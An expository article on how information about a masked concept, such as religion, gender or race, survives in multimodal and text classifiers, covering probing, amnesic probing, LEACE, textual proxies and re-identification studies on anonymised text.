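# Residual concept information after masking in multimodal classifiers

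## Multimodal classifiers, concepts and masking

A multimodal classifier is a machine-learning model that takes in more than one kind of data, usually a text and an image, and sorts the pair into categories such as "hateful" and "harmless". Researchers often want to know how heavily such a model relies on one property of its input, such as whether a post mentions a religion, and sometimes want to stop it from relying on that property at all. For both purposes, they usually hide or delete the property and run the model again. But such a property usually appears in more than one place, so the picture may still reveal the religion after the word is blanked out. Residual information is whatever still allows a person or a program to infer the property after the removal.

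Much of the research uses internet memes, because a meme's meaning often depends on both its picture and its text. Kiela, Firooz and colleagues (2020), in *The Hateful Memes Challenge*, give the example of "love the way you smell today". That sentence and a photograph of a skunk are each harmless, but together they make an insult. The team, at Facebook AI, built a dataset of 10,000 memes around this effect. For the hateful memes, annotators looked for a replacement picture or caption that would make the meme harmless, such as roses instead of the skunk, so that a model using only the text or only the picture would do badly.

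### From words and pixels to a score

In an invented example, a meme shows a mosque at dusk and a man checking his watch, with the caption "Muslims waiting for sunset like". It is a mild joke about Ramadan, when observant Muslims fast until sunset. The text is denoted T, the image V and the pair X. The classifier maps X to a numerical score f, which should be high for hateful memes and low for this one.

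VisualBERT (Li, Yatskar and colleagues, 2019) is an old model, but it shows the steps clearly. The model splits the caption into words or pieces of words and looks up a vector, a list of 768 numbers, for each. It adds to each a vector for the word's position and another that marks it as text. An object detector draws boxes around the things it finds in the image, perhaps the mosque, the man and the watch, and a second network turns the contents of each box into a vector. All the vectors then go together through twelve layers of a Transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. In each layer, self-attention updates every vector with a weighted mixture of the others, so after a few layers the vector for "waiting" can contain information about the mosque.

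The model turns the whole meme into one vector, a list of numbers called the representation, H. A small final network then converts H into the score.

Multimodal classifiers differ in where they combine text and image. *What Improves Multimodal Misinformation Detection?* (2026) describes three schemes. Early fusion concatenates the text and image vectors and trains one classifier on the result. Mid fusion trains a separate classifier on each vector and combines their raw scores, while late fusion combines their probabilities. Kiela and colleagues use the names differently, calling concatenation "middle" fusion and reserving "early" for models like VisualBERT, in which words and image regions interact inside the network. This interaction makes a concept harder to remove, because traces of it can end up in vectors that originally represented something else.

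Newer systems follow the same general design. The classifier in *Small Cues, Big Consequences* (Sharma and Patil, 2026) takes its vectors from CLIP, a ready-made pair of text and image encoders. It matches individual words to patches of the picture and combines those matches with a summary of the whole meme. *Learn Before You Judge* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a multimodal language model to answer "yes" or "no" to whether a meme is hateful, and computes the score from the probabilities of the two words. This system reaches 83.5% accuracy on the Hateful Memes data. In 2020, the best model reached about 69% and trained human annotators reached 84.7%.

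The more common metric is AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting half. If two hateful memes score 0.9 and 0.4 and two harmless ones score 0.6 and 0.2, three of the four possible pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. On the 2020 Hateful Memes test set, the better of two image-only models reached 0.58, a text-only model 0.69 and the best multimodal model 0.75. The text-only model therefore achieved most of the best model's improvement over guessing, even though the dataset was built to prevent this.

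On HarMeme, a different set of memes about COVID-19, Sharma and Patil report an AUROC of 0.93 for their trained classifier and 0.78 for the best of four general-purpose models without task training. This gap probably overstates the difference in performance. AUROC measures how well a model's scores rank examples, and the general-purpose models were prompted to output only 0 or 1, which allows very little ranking.

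### Concepts, interventions and probes

A concept is a property of an input that a person can name. In *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) describe it as a unit above low-level features such as pixels, for example "car" or "night time". In the invented meme, the concept C is "mentions a religion" and the task label Y is "hateful or not". The word "Muslims" is only one expression of the concept. The mosque also expresses it, and so does waiting for sunset, though less directly.

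Masking means hiding or replacing the parts of an input that express a concept. A researcher might replace "Muslims" in the caption with a neutral placeholder and cover the mosque in the photograph with a grey rectangle. Li and colleagues used masking for a different purpose when they trained VisualBERT. They hid some words of a caption and trained the model to predict them from the remaining words and the image. The model was therefore trained to fill in the kind of information that masking a concept removes.

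An intervention deliberately changes the concept, in the input or inside the model, and is meant to keep everything else fixed. Goyal and colleagues imagine a dataset in which cars and bicycles tend to appear together. Editing the cars out of the bicycle pictures leaves the classifier's output for "bicycle" virtually unchanged. The cars therefore correlate with the decision but don't cause it, and a method that looked only at correlations could easily mistake them for a cause.

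Clean interventions are hard to carry out. To test whether a "doctor" classifier depends on gender, one would have to replace each male doctor with a woman dressed and positioned in the same way. For the Ramadan meme, it is hard even to define a clean intervention, because removing religion means changing the word, the building and the reason for watching the sun, which leaves little else to hold fixed. Masking is best thought of as an attempted intervention that may fail.

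A probe is a small classifier trained to predict the concept from the representation. For example, a researcher collects H for several thousand memes, labels each meme for whether it mentions a religion, and trains the probe on these pairs. If the probe can then identify religious memes that were not in its training data, H contains the information. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) stress in *Amnesic Probing* that a successful probe shows the information can be extracted, but is not evidence that the model uses it.

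### Two reasons to suppress a concept

One reason is debiasing, which means stopping the model from using the concept. Kiela and colleagues worried that words like "black" or "white" might appear with hate speech so often in the training data that a model would flag the words themselves. Their worry was reasonable, since Bandyopadhyay, Hasanuzzaman and Ekbal (2024), in *Seeing Through VisualBERT*, attribute one of their classifier's false alarms to the mere presence of the name "Mohammed".

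Debiasing can target properties of documents as well as of people. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) applies it to document search, where the language of a Swiss court summary distorts the measured similarity between texts. Erasing the concept "language" from the vectors makes it easier to find the summary's counterpart in another language.

Privacy is a closely related problem. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) consider hospitals that share vectors computed from chest X-rays so that others can detect a collapsed lung. The hospitals would rather not reveal which patients have a chest tube. The aim here is to hide the concept from whoever receives the vectors, but the technical task is much the same.

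The other reason is to explain the model by measuring how much it used the concept. Elazar and colleagues start from the intuition that deleting a property a model needs for its task should hurt its performance. They removed part-of-speech information (noun, verb and so on) from the representations of the language model BERT, and its accuracy at predicting words fell from 94% to 62%. Any damage to a representation might lower accuracy, so they compared this with removing an equal number of random directions, which lowered accuracy only to about 90%. They concluded that the model relies on parts of speech.

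Masking errors matter differently for fairness and for explanation. Someone who wants a fair moderation system may accept losing a little accuracy along with the bias. An explanation measures how much a concept moved the score, so any damage that masking does to other information distorts the measurement.

### Three places to do it

The most direct place to mask a concept is the input. *OCCAM* (2026) presents a method that finds the image region showing a concept, removes it, and records how far an image classifier's score for the originally predicted class falls. The method needs no access to the model's internals, but it requires every expression of the concept to lie inside the removed region, a condition that is hard to meet with memes.

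A researcher can also leave the input alone and edit the representation. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from 2026, describes the basic version. A probe separates inputs with the property from inputs without it along some direction in the space of possible representations. If w is that direction, as a vector of length one, the edit replaces H with

H′ = H − (w·H)w

which flattens H along w and leaves the other directions as they were. Elazar and colleagues chose this place partly because rewriting inputs is difficult. It has another attraction for multimodal models: traces of the word and traces of the mosque both have to pass through H on their way to the score, so one edit could in principle catch both. In practice the edit catches whatever the probe found.

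Some models have a separate input for concepts, which provides a third place to mask them. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues gave VisualBERT a weighted sum of vectors for 18 concepts, such as "racism", "holocaust" and "anti-muslim", in addition to the text and the image. They set one weight to zero to switch that concept off, and use the change in the model's output to measure its effect. This intervention is simple because it doesn't require repainting pixels or estimating a direction.

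However, the switch controls only its own channel. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports on a related design, in which a layer of named concepts sits beside a second pathway for everything else. When the list of concepts was incomplete, these models beat a linear classifier that had the true value of every listed concept, so useful information was evidently arriving through the second pathway.

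### The central question

An appendix to the 2024 meme paper lists questions and answers. The sixth question is whether the effect that the method measures can be trusted if, after a concept is masked, "its information in the text and image remains".

When the weight of "anti-muslim" is set to zero for the Ramadan meme, VisualBERT still receives the word "Muslims" and the picture of the mosque unchanged. If the score hardly moves, the concept may not have mattered, or it may have mattered a great deal and influenced the decision through the caption. Masking in the other two places leaves the same uncertainty, because a mask over the word leaves the mosque, and an edit along one direction of H leaves the other directions.

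### Removing too little and removing too much

That question concerns the error of removing too little. The opposite error is removing too much, including things that have nothing to do with the concept. Blacking out the whole photograph would hide the mosque, but it would also hide the man, the watch and the dusk, and any change in the score could be due to their removal.

*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) measures each error separately. Completeness measures how fully the intervention removes the concept, and selectivity measures how well it leaves other properties unchanged. An intervention that does nothing has perfect selectivity, so the paper combines the two scores with a harmonic mean, which is low when either score is low. For example, a completeness of 0.2 and a selectivity of 1 give a harmonic mean of 0.33, compared with an ordinary average of 0.6.

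*MANCE* (2026) also measures erasure and damage separately. It trains a new probe after the erasure to test whether the concept is still recoverable, and checks how well a probe can still recover a control concept that should have survived. It then compares erasure methods at equal levels of damage.

*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) describes a trade-off in which more powerful interventions may cause more "collateral damage", but a single intervention can remove too much and too little at once. He and colleagues show how this happens when the concept and the task label tend to occur together. Erasing the concept across the whole dataset can remove directions that the task needs and still leave the concept detectable among inputs that share a label.

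The choice of removal method can greatly change the result. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated part of the BERT study. They first removed information about grammatical relations between words with the original method, which trains one probe after another and deletes each direction found. Word-prediction accuracy fell from 94% to 9%. Removing the same number of random directions instead lowered it to 5%, so the drop is not evidence that the model needs grammatical information.

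With LEACE, a method designed to change the representation as little as possible, accuracy fell only to 87%, and the matching random removal barely lowered it. For parts of speech, LEACE produced a drop of four points, compared with 32 in the original study. But LEACE guarantees protection only against linear probes, and a more flexible probe may still recover the concept. These drops could therefore understate how much the model relies on the concept, which was also the concern readers had about the meme paper.

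## What it means for a concept to remain: present, recoverable or used

Suppose a researcher masks the word "Muslims" and the mosque in the Ramadan meme and concludes that the concept of religion "remains" in the representation H. That could mean that H still depends statistically on whether the meme mentioned a religion, that a probe can still recover this information from H, or that the classifier's score still responds to it. Researchers often treat these claims as the same, though evidence for one can be poor evidence for another.

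### Three definitions

A concept is present in H when H and C are statistically dependent. The standard measure is mutual information,

I(H;C) = Σ p(h,c) log₂ [ p(h,c) / (p(h) p(c)) ]

where the sum runs over all combinations of a representation h and a concept value c. It equals zero exactly when H and C are independent, and for a yes-or-no concept it cannot exceed one bit.

Saying that C is present in H is a weak claim. Under the data-processing inequality, no computation on an input can add information about C that the input lacked, so H can at most preserve what was already in the words and pixels. The raw pixels of the mosque therefore "contain" religion as fully as any representation computed from them could. *Before the Choice* (2026) accordingly treats the open question about a model's internal states as how the model organises and uses existing information.

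A concept is recoverable when some probe from a stated class, trained on stated data, predicts it better than a constant guess on new inputs. Su and Zhang (2026), in *Encoding, Decodability, and Use*, tie a claim of recoverability to a particular representation, a family of probes and a tolerated error. Their experiment shows that the amount of data also matters. They tried to read a drone's radial velocity (how fast it approaches or recedes) from a video model's representation, and the best correlation was 0.08. But they calculated that their sample was large enough to reliably detect only correlations of about 0.6 or more, so the failed probe was weak evidence that the information was missing.

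A successful probe may have learned a proxy for the concept. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) uses a stricter test, in which the same probe's prediction must reverse when a minimal edit to the input reverses the fact in question, and control probes must stay at chance.

A concept is used when changing it, with everything else fixed, changes the output f for at least some inputs. Use is therefore a property of the classifier, unlike presence, which is a property of the representation. Su and Zhang compare the distribution of outputs under two interventions, P(f | do(C=1)) and P(f | do(C=0)), where "do" means setting the concept rather than observing it.

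The choice of which output to examine also matters. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) describes a toy model that always chooses the same class, although one of its scores determines the correct answer exactly. Anyone who looked only at the choices would think the information was gone. Similarly, a concept can change a meme's hatefulness score without pushing it over the threshold.

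In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) find similar distinctions in neuroscience and philosophy. They distinguish information that a system uses from information that would be useful for its goals. A rat looking for food in a maze doesn't need to know the texture of the walls, but that information becomes useful if the rat wants to climb out.

### Which claim implies which

If a concept C is recoverable from a representation H, it is present in H. If H and C were independent, no function of H could predict C better than a constant guess, except by luck on a small test set.

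A probe can fail even when H depends on the concept, sometimes because the measure of success is too coarse. Suppose 90% of memes with one value of H mention a religion, and 60% of those with the other value do. H depends on the concept, but the best guess is "yes" in both cases, so no probe can be more accurate than one that always answers "yes". Su and Zhang prove a similar result for a numerical concept C that is normally distributed with mean zero and variance one. If H = C², H gives the size of C but not its sign, and even the most flexible probe has an average squared error of at least 1, which is no better than guessing zero every time.

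A concept can be recoverable from a representation without the classifier using it. Suppose a representation H has two independent coordinates, C and Z, and the classifier computes f = 0·C + 1·Z. A probe can read C perfectly from its coordinate, but changing C never changes f. Su and Zhang prove this with essentially the same construction.

A stranger case uses the logical operation XOR ("exclusive or"), which gives 1 when two bits differ and 0 when they match. Let C and Y be independent fair coin flips, and let H = C XOR Y. If H is 1, it is equally likely that C = 1 and Y = 0 or that C = 0 and Y = 1. C is also equally likely to be 0 or 1 if H is 0, so I(H;C) = 0 and no probe on H can predict C better than chance.

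If the probe also receives the task label Y, it is always right, because H equals C when Y = 0 and 1 − C when Y = 1, so I(H;C | Y) = 1 bit. A researcher who finds no trace of religion when testing all memes together can still identify every religious meme among the hateful ones by testing those separately. This is an extreme form of conditional leakage, which is information about the concept that remains among inputs with the same task label.

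The XOR case also shows that a classifier can use a concept that is not present in H on its own. If f = H, flipping C while holding Y fixed flips the output for every meme. Yet comparing the two output distributions, as in Su and Zhang's definition, would reveal no use, because the individual changes of +1 and −1 cancel and half the outputs are 1 whether C is set to 0 or to 1. But if a researcher sets C at random and the output distribution does shift, H must depend on C, because the classifier computes f from H.

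A small change to the example separates linear from nonlinear probes. Let H contain both Y and C XOR Y. The concept is now fully present, since C is 1 exactly when the two coordinates differ:

| Y | C XOR Y | C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

The inputs with C = 0 and those with C = 1 have the same average position, (½, ½). Logistic regression, a common linear probe, therefore ends training with zero weight on both coordinates and gives every input a 50% probability of C = 1. A line drawn by hand could still get three of the four cases right, so "at chance" describes the trained probe, not every linear classifier. A small nonlinear network can classify all four correctly.

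Similarly, according to Baker and colleagues, the signals leaving the retina contain an object's identity in a form that a linear probe cannot read. Later stages of the visual system convert it into a form that a linear probe can read.

### Recoverable but apparently unused

Real models often contain information they do not seem to need. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained one group of models only on sentence pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. They then trained probes to tell past from present tense in a separate set of sentences.

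For one typical design, the probe was right 82.8% of the time, compared with 82.9% for a model trained on the same amount of ordinary data. Guessing would have given 50%. Most of the information came from the pretrained word vectors the models started with. When the team started a similar model with random word vectors instead, the probe's accuracy fell from 82% to 61%.

In their amnesic probing experiments, Elazar and colleagues removed information about parts of speech and other properties, including whether a word begins a phrase. A linear probe on BERT's final representation was right about this 85% of the time, compared with 59% for always giving the more common answer. After the researchers deleted 36 directions, a fresh linear probe did no better than guessing, while BERT's accuracy at predicting words rose from 94.0% to 94.2%. Removing information about whether a word ends a phrase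 gave the same pattern.

Across the six properties in the study, a probe's accuracy did not correlate significantly with the damage from removing the property. Six properties are too few to rule out a relationship, but the result for phrase boundaries alone shows that a high probe score does not guarantee an effect on the output.

As another control, Elazar and colleagues tested whether the removal had destroyed more than the intended property. They gave the model the correct value of the deleted property and retrained the word-prediction layer. Accuracy recovered to 97% for parts of speech but only 74% for grammatical relations, so removing grammatical relations must have removed other useful information too. This fits the later finding by Dobrzeniecka and colleagues that a gentler removal method does far less damage.

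The result for phrase boundaries applies only to the layer and conditions tested. A second experiment hid the word that BERT had to predict, as in its original training. Removing information about phrase starts then lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, and removing information about phrase ends lowered it to 56.2%. Removing this information from the middle layers lowered accuracy more than removing it from the final layer. BERT may use the information in its middle layers and keep it afterwards without using it.

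### Is an unused concept harmless?

A concept that the classifier doesn't use does no harm as long as the classifier is fixed and the inputs are familiar. If the religion coordinate has zero weight, two memes that differ only in religion get the same score, and erasing the coordinate changes nothing. But the concept could do harm if either the classifier or the inputs change.

Zero weight describes only the current final layer. Suppose a company retrains that layer on new memes, half of which mention a religion, and codes the concept as +1 for those and −1 for the others. Let p be the probability of "hateful" that the model assigns before retraining. With logistic regression, the first training step changes the weight on the concept in proportion to the average of

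(Y − p) · C

If p is 0.5 for every meme, but annotators labelled 80% of the religious memes and 20% of the others as hateful, this average is 0.3, and the weight immediately moves away from zero. If erasure had set the coordinate to zero for every meme, the average would also be zero, and this coordinate could not bring the concept back.

Earlier work on probing dealt with a model's current output. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) extends the idea of use to how a network responds to further training.

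New inputs can have a similar effect without any retraining. Suppose f = Z + C·U, where U is 1 if the picture contains a flag and 0 otherwise. If the test data contain no flags, changing C never affects the score and the concept appears unused, but changing C would affect the score of any meme with a flag. The same doubt applies to the models that Ravichander and colleagues trained only on the past tense. Nothing in the training encouraged those models to use tense or to ignore it, so their response to sentences in the present tense could be anything.

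Elazar and colleagues also found that later layers can restore information that an earlier removal seemed to delete. They made part-of-speech information unreadable to a linear probe at one of BERT's first seven layers, then let the remaining layers run as usual. New probes on those later layers scored only about 6 to 13 points below their normal accuracy. The linear removal had left enough information for the later layers to make most of the property easily readable again.

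These replies have a limit, because the same reasoning would make every photograph of a mosque a hazard. Removing every trace of a concept is rarely realistic. If nobody will retrain a classifier, the relevant standard is whether it uses the remaining information. Recoverability is a better standard for vectors that a hospital shares with strangers, because the recipients can train any model they like on them. When a researcher masks a concept to measure its effect, the remaining information matters only to the extent that the classifier uses it. But the classifier usually learned from unmasked inputs, where the remaining clues were available and often helpful, so it may have learned to use them.

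### Looking for use inside the model

Editing a concept at the layer where it is easiest to decode may have little effect on a model's output. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) studies how a language model represents its user's expertise. A probe decodes this best at layer 8, but editing the representation there does not change the output. The same edit starts to affect the output only near layer 36. The evidence comes from one model and 28 base conversations, so the exact layers may not generalise. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) describes a similar pattern in human vision, where researchers can decode an object's category from many parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorise the object.

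A second difficulty is deciding which part of H belongs to the concept. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023) divides the representation into a concept direction and everything else. In its example language, "go" appears only in the singular ("goes", 70% of the time) and "walk" only in the plural ("walk", 30%). Erasing the direction for singular and plural doesn't remove the verb's identity, which determines the number, so the rest of the representation still contains all 0.88 bits of information about the concept. Reducing this to zero would require deleting the verb's identity too.

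Under the definition of presence, the correct erasure counts as a complete failure. Guerner and colleagues therefore break the correlation before measuring. They combine the concept part of one representation with the remainder of another, chosen independently, and see what the model predicts from the mixtures. On this measure, LEACE removed an average of 64% of the concept information across their models and concepts, which included grammatical features and opinions in restaurant reviews.

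The researchers also tested directly whether models can use the concept direction. In the older language models GPT-2 and Llama 2, they replaced the value of H along that direction with values from singular or plural contexts. The models then preferred the matching verb form almost as often as they had originally preferred the grammatical one. The same intervention failed for grammatical gender in a smaller French model, which the researchers attribute to the model itself. The intervention on singular and plural worked even though the direction alone supplied only about half of the information about grammatical number. Controlling the output therefore shows that a model can use a direction, but not that the rest of H is free of the concept.

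Such edits can also change more than the concept. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) regenerated texts after an intervention while keeping fixed the random draws behind the original word choices. Interventions on gender sometimes altered unrelated parts of a text.

Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, studied these questions in models that combine images and text. They showed Qwen3-VL-8B a national flag and asked for the country's capital. To test whether the model used the country to find the answer, they ran it on a Canadian flag and an Australian one, then replaced the country-related part of the Canadian run with its Australian counterpart. The answer changed from "Ottawa" to "Canberra", although the picture was still a Canadian flag.

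The result depended on how broadly the concept was defined. Each country was represented by directions associated with words in the model's vocabulary. Editing about eight directions for forms of the country's name redirected fewer than half of the answers about capitals. Editing five directions chosen to reconstruct the model's internal state redirected nearly all of them. For Canada, a larger set chosen this way included "maple" as well as "Canada" and "Canadian", so an edit that covered only the name would have missed part of what the model used.

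Huang and Wang then tested whether the model needed the country-related part. They ran the model on a plain grey image, which normally led to a wrong answer, and inserted the country-related part from the flag run. With up to 35 directions per country, this restored the correct capital in about 85% of cases. When they instead replaced that part of the flag run with its grey-image equivalent, the model usually still answered correctly. The selected part was both sufficient to restore the answer and necessary for the original one in only 15% of cases.

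The model can evidently use these directions, but it can usually answer without them. Some of the country information may lie outside the chosen directions, or the model may have stored the capital separately. When removing a concept changes nothing, that is therefore weaker evidence that the model doesn't use the concept, and this also applies to the inference about phrase boundaries in BERT. The problem may grow with scale, since across nine models from three families, the larger the model, the less often its answer depended on the selected part.

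## How a masked concept survives in text

Masking software usually works from a list of words, but a caption can express a concept without using any of them. The remaining words enter the classifier unchanged, and each may carry a little information about the concept.

### Proxies, names and places

In the Ramadan meme, masking turns "Muslims waiting for sunset like" into "[masked] waiting for sunset like". The phrase "waiting for sunset" is a proxy for religion because it is especially common in jokes about Ramadan. It raises the probability that the hidden word was "Muslims", although the word could also have been "photographers".

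Topics can also act as proxies for a masked concept. *Machine learning data sources in pediatric sleep research* examined clinical notes on 44,244 young patients and found that keywords about sleep predicted a patient's race or ethnicity with an average AUROC of 0.72.

Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Write It Like You See It*, deleted racial terms from hospital nursing notes and looked for other words that still separated Black patients from white ones. "Asthma" and "sickle", from sickle cell disease, were associated with Black patients, and "pale" and "reddened" with white ones. In "[masked] man with asthma", the word "asthma" therefore still makes it more likely that the patient is Black. Less obvious wording could also matter. Adding a sentence containing "loving and caring" to one excerpt changed a model's prediction from Black to white.

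Names and places are often stronger clues. If "Eid" is masked in "Fatima drove to Dearborn for the Eid sale", the name and the city are still clues to the missing word, because Fatima is a common name among Muslims and Dearborn, Michigan, has a large Muslim population. Adam and colleagues removed neighbourhoods, area codes and hospital names from one of their two datasets because these were proxies for race.

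A text can also identify a place without naming it. *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) discusses a Reddit comment whose writer walked over to see "this left shark thing" live after final exams. The phrase refers to the 2015 Super Bowl halftime show in Glendale, Arizona. Software that masks place names leaves the comment unchanged because it contains none.

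### Grammar, dialect and style

In many languages, other words in a sentence have to agree with the masked word. The German sentence "Sie ist eine erfahrene Beraterin" means "She is an experienced consultant". Masking the pronoun gives "[masked] ist eine erfahrene Beraterin", but the article, the adjective ending and the suffix "-in" still mark the consultant as a woman. Changing the noun to the masculine "Berater" would still leave the feminine article and adjective ending.

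Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, removed all three kinds of clue. They had language models write German résumés from 30 real job-matching profiles, combining each profile with 40 different names. They then deleted the names, neutralised gendered nouns, removed function words such as articles and reduced the other words to their dictionary forms. A simple classifier based on word frequencies could still reliably tell résumés written for men's names from those written for women's, because the two groups differed in which gender-neutral words they used for similar meanings. The qualifications were identical, so the language models had introduced these differences in response to the name. Traces of whether the name was Turkish or German were much weaker.

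Dialect can leave similar traces in text written by people. Masking "Black" in "We're Black and we been knowing that" leaves "been knowing", a feature of African American English that means "have known for a long time". Spelling, punctuation and favourite phrases can also be informative. Researchers have recovered race, gender and age from representations of tweets even after adversarial training meant to hide these attributes.

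### Coded expressions and the mask itself

People who expect moderation often avoid the words a moderator would look for. Masking the word "Jewish" changes "Jewish bankers did this" to "[masked] bankers did this", but it doesn't change "(((bankers))) did this", where the triple parentheses are an antisemitic code for "Jewish".

In *RAT-Bench*, Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured how much unusual wording weakens anonymisation. They generated texts about fictional people, ran them through 12 anonymisation tools and asked a language model to recover the personal details. They counted a person as re-identified if the model found a direct identifier, such as a phone number, or enough other details to narrow the US population to fewer than five people. On average, the model re-identified 44% of people when the text stated the details in a standard form and 69% when it used slang, odd formatting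 or similar disguises. When the text only implied the details, the rate was 32% without anonymisation and still 28% with it. These figures measure re-identification, which can require several facts at once, but a tool that misses a disguised birth date would probably also miss a disguised reference to religion.

The placeholder left by masking can reveal that the concept was there. If a researcher masks only religious words, a placeholder appears in "[masked] waiting for sunset like" but not in "Cats waiting for dinner like". A probe can then find every caption that named a religion by detecting placeholders. A labelled placeholder such as "[RELIGION]" makes this even easier.

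The words around a plain placeholder can help identify the masked word. In "She converted to [masked] last year", few words other than the name of a religion would fit. In "an [masked] priest", the article suggests "Anglican" or "Orthodox" and makes "Catholic" unlikely. If the software inserts one placeholder for each piece of a word, the number of placeholders also indicates the word's length.

One remedy is to mask some unrelated words in the other captions, so that a placeholder no longer indicates the concept. Another is to use real words instead of placeholders. Alexander, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters*, replaced male terms with female ones because they worried that neutral placeholders would disrupt the grammar. Under this rule, "He thanked his wife" and "She thanked her husband" both become "She thanked her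 wife".

### Why language models are good at filling the gap

VisualBERT and BERT learned language partly by filling in blanks. For each blank, the model assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary, and the penalty for that guess is

−log P(hidden word | everything still visible)

which is small if the model gave the correct word a high probability. The average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each word really occurs in that context. Training therefore pushes the model to use every clue in the surrounding words, including the clues that masking leaves behind.

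The model can recover the concept without identifying the exact word. Adding its probabilities for "Muslims", "Catholics", "Hindus" and so on gives the probability that the blank hides a religious group. Identifying the exact word is harder but often possible. In the amnesic probing experiments, BERT guessed more than half of the hidden words exactly.

A classifier built on a model trained to fill in blanks starts with the associations that model learned, even though it no longer has to perform that task. Through self-attention, the placeholder's vector may also contain something close to a guess at the missing word. Models that write text, such as GPT-4 and Llama, learn similar associations by predicting the next word.

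### How weak clues add up

Five weak clues can be enough for a confident guess. Suppose half of all captions mention a religion, and a masked caption has five words left. Each of these words is 1.5 times as likely to appear when the concept is present as when it is absent. Suppose also that the words are independent given the concept, so that once it is known whether a caption mentions a religion, seeing one word makes the others no more or less likely. Bayes' rule then multiplies the prior odds by one ratio for each word:

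P(C=1 | words) / P(C=0 | words) = [P(C=1) / P(C=0)] × 1.5⁵ = 1 × 7.59

The odds are about 7.6 to 1, or a probability of about 88% (7.59 / 8.59). Masking one more word lowers this only to about 84%. The starting odds matter more. If only one caption in ten mentions a religion, the same five words give a probability of about 46%.

Words in real text are rarely independent. If the five words form a stock phrase and always appear together, the last four add no information beyond the first, and the odds are only 1.5 to 1, or 60%. If three of them form such a phrase and the other two are independent, the phrase counts as one word and the probability is 77%.

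Dependence can also make the evidence stronger. On its own, "fasting" might suggest a diet and "sunset" a holiday photograph, but a caption with both words is probably about Ramadan. If the pair is ten times as likely when the concept is present as when it is absent, it contributes a factor of 10 instead of 1.5² = 2.25. With the other three words unchanged, the odds rise to about 34 to 1, or 97%. The general rule is to calculate each word's ratio given the words already counted. A language model can learn such combinations, while a method that scores words one at a time would miss them.

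### What classifiers recover from scrubbed text

De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*, collected 397,340 online biographies of people in 28 occupations. They deleted each person's first name and eleven gendered words, such as "she" and "Mr", and trained classifiers to predict gender from the rest. To prevent the classifiers from learning that most nurses are women, they used equal numbers of men and women from each of 21 occupations, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. A classifier that used only which words appeared was right 65.5% of the time, and a neural network that also used their order was right 68.2% of the time.

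The network relied most on "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female". Several of these refer to gender directly, so a longer list would have removed some of the remaining information. But the researchers found so many words correlated with gender that they thought it infeasible to delete them all. A network trained to predict occupations from the scrubbed biographies gave more weight to "women" than one trained on the originals.

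*How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (2022) reports a similar result for a language model's representations of biographies. A probe identified gender correctly 90.7% of the time with the original text and 68.8% after scrubbing. *What's in a Name?* (2019) had suggested that deleting names and pronouns probably removed most of the information about race and gender. If guessing gives about 50%, scrubbing removed just over half of the probe's advantage over guessing, but nearly half remained.

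Adam and colleagues used much more text per person, pooling all the nursing notes for each of 28,032 patients at a Boston hospital and 29,807 at one in New York. After they removed racial terms, their best models separated Black from white patients with AUROCs of 0.83 and 0.78. Deleting the 25 most predictive words for each race from the Boston notes lowered the AUROC only to 0.73, which is consistent with the information being spread over many weak clues.

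The researchers also asked 42 physicians to guess patients' race from ten redacted notes. They had chosen four notes that the model classified correctly, four that it got wrong and two on which it was unsure. The physicians were right 54% of the time, and the researchers concluded that models can detect something human experts can't. But with that selection of notes, the model would have done little better than the physicians.

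Their simulation is stronger evidence that the remaining information can bias a model's recommendations. They invented a treatment that white patients received more often than equally eligible Black patients, then trained a model on the redacted notes to recommend it. A gap of 30 percentage points in the training data produced a gap of nearly 10 points in the model's recommendations.

Some leakage results are weaker than they first appear. Alexander and colleagues studied 8,992 recommendation letters for a US medical residency programme. With the original wording, a classifier identified the applicant's gender almost perfectly. After the researchers made all gendered words female and retrained the classifier, it was right 63% of the time, which they describe as well above chance. But always answering "male" would have been right 69% of the time, because 69% of the letters were for men. The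 classifier recognised 74% of the men and 40% of the women, an average of 57%, compared with 50% for guessing, so some information evidently remained, but not much.

Masking more words that seemed to indicate gender lowered this average by about one point. Llama 2's accuracy rose to 69% when the researchers retrained it on these letters. But its other scores match those of a model that answers "male" every time, so this result is weak evidence of how much information the extra masking removed.

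### Inference without training

The classifiers in these studies needed thousands of labelled examples, but a large language model can often make such inferences from its general knowledge. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), GPT-4 inferred where people lived with about 86% accuracy before standard anonymisation and about 55% after it.

Staab and colleagues tested how well GPT-4 could infer eight attributes, including age, sex, location and occupation, from the comments in 426 Reddit profiles. It was right 86.7% of the time with the original comments and 66.3% of the time after a commercial tool from Microsoft had masked them. In a different method, one language model guessed the attributes and another rewrote the clues it had used. After five rounds, accuracy fell to 41.6%. These averages have no single chance level, because a random guess is much more likely to be right about someone's sex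 than about their city.

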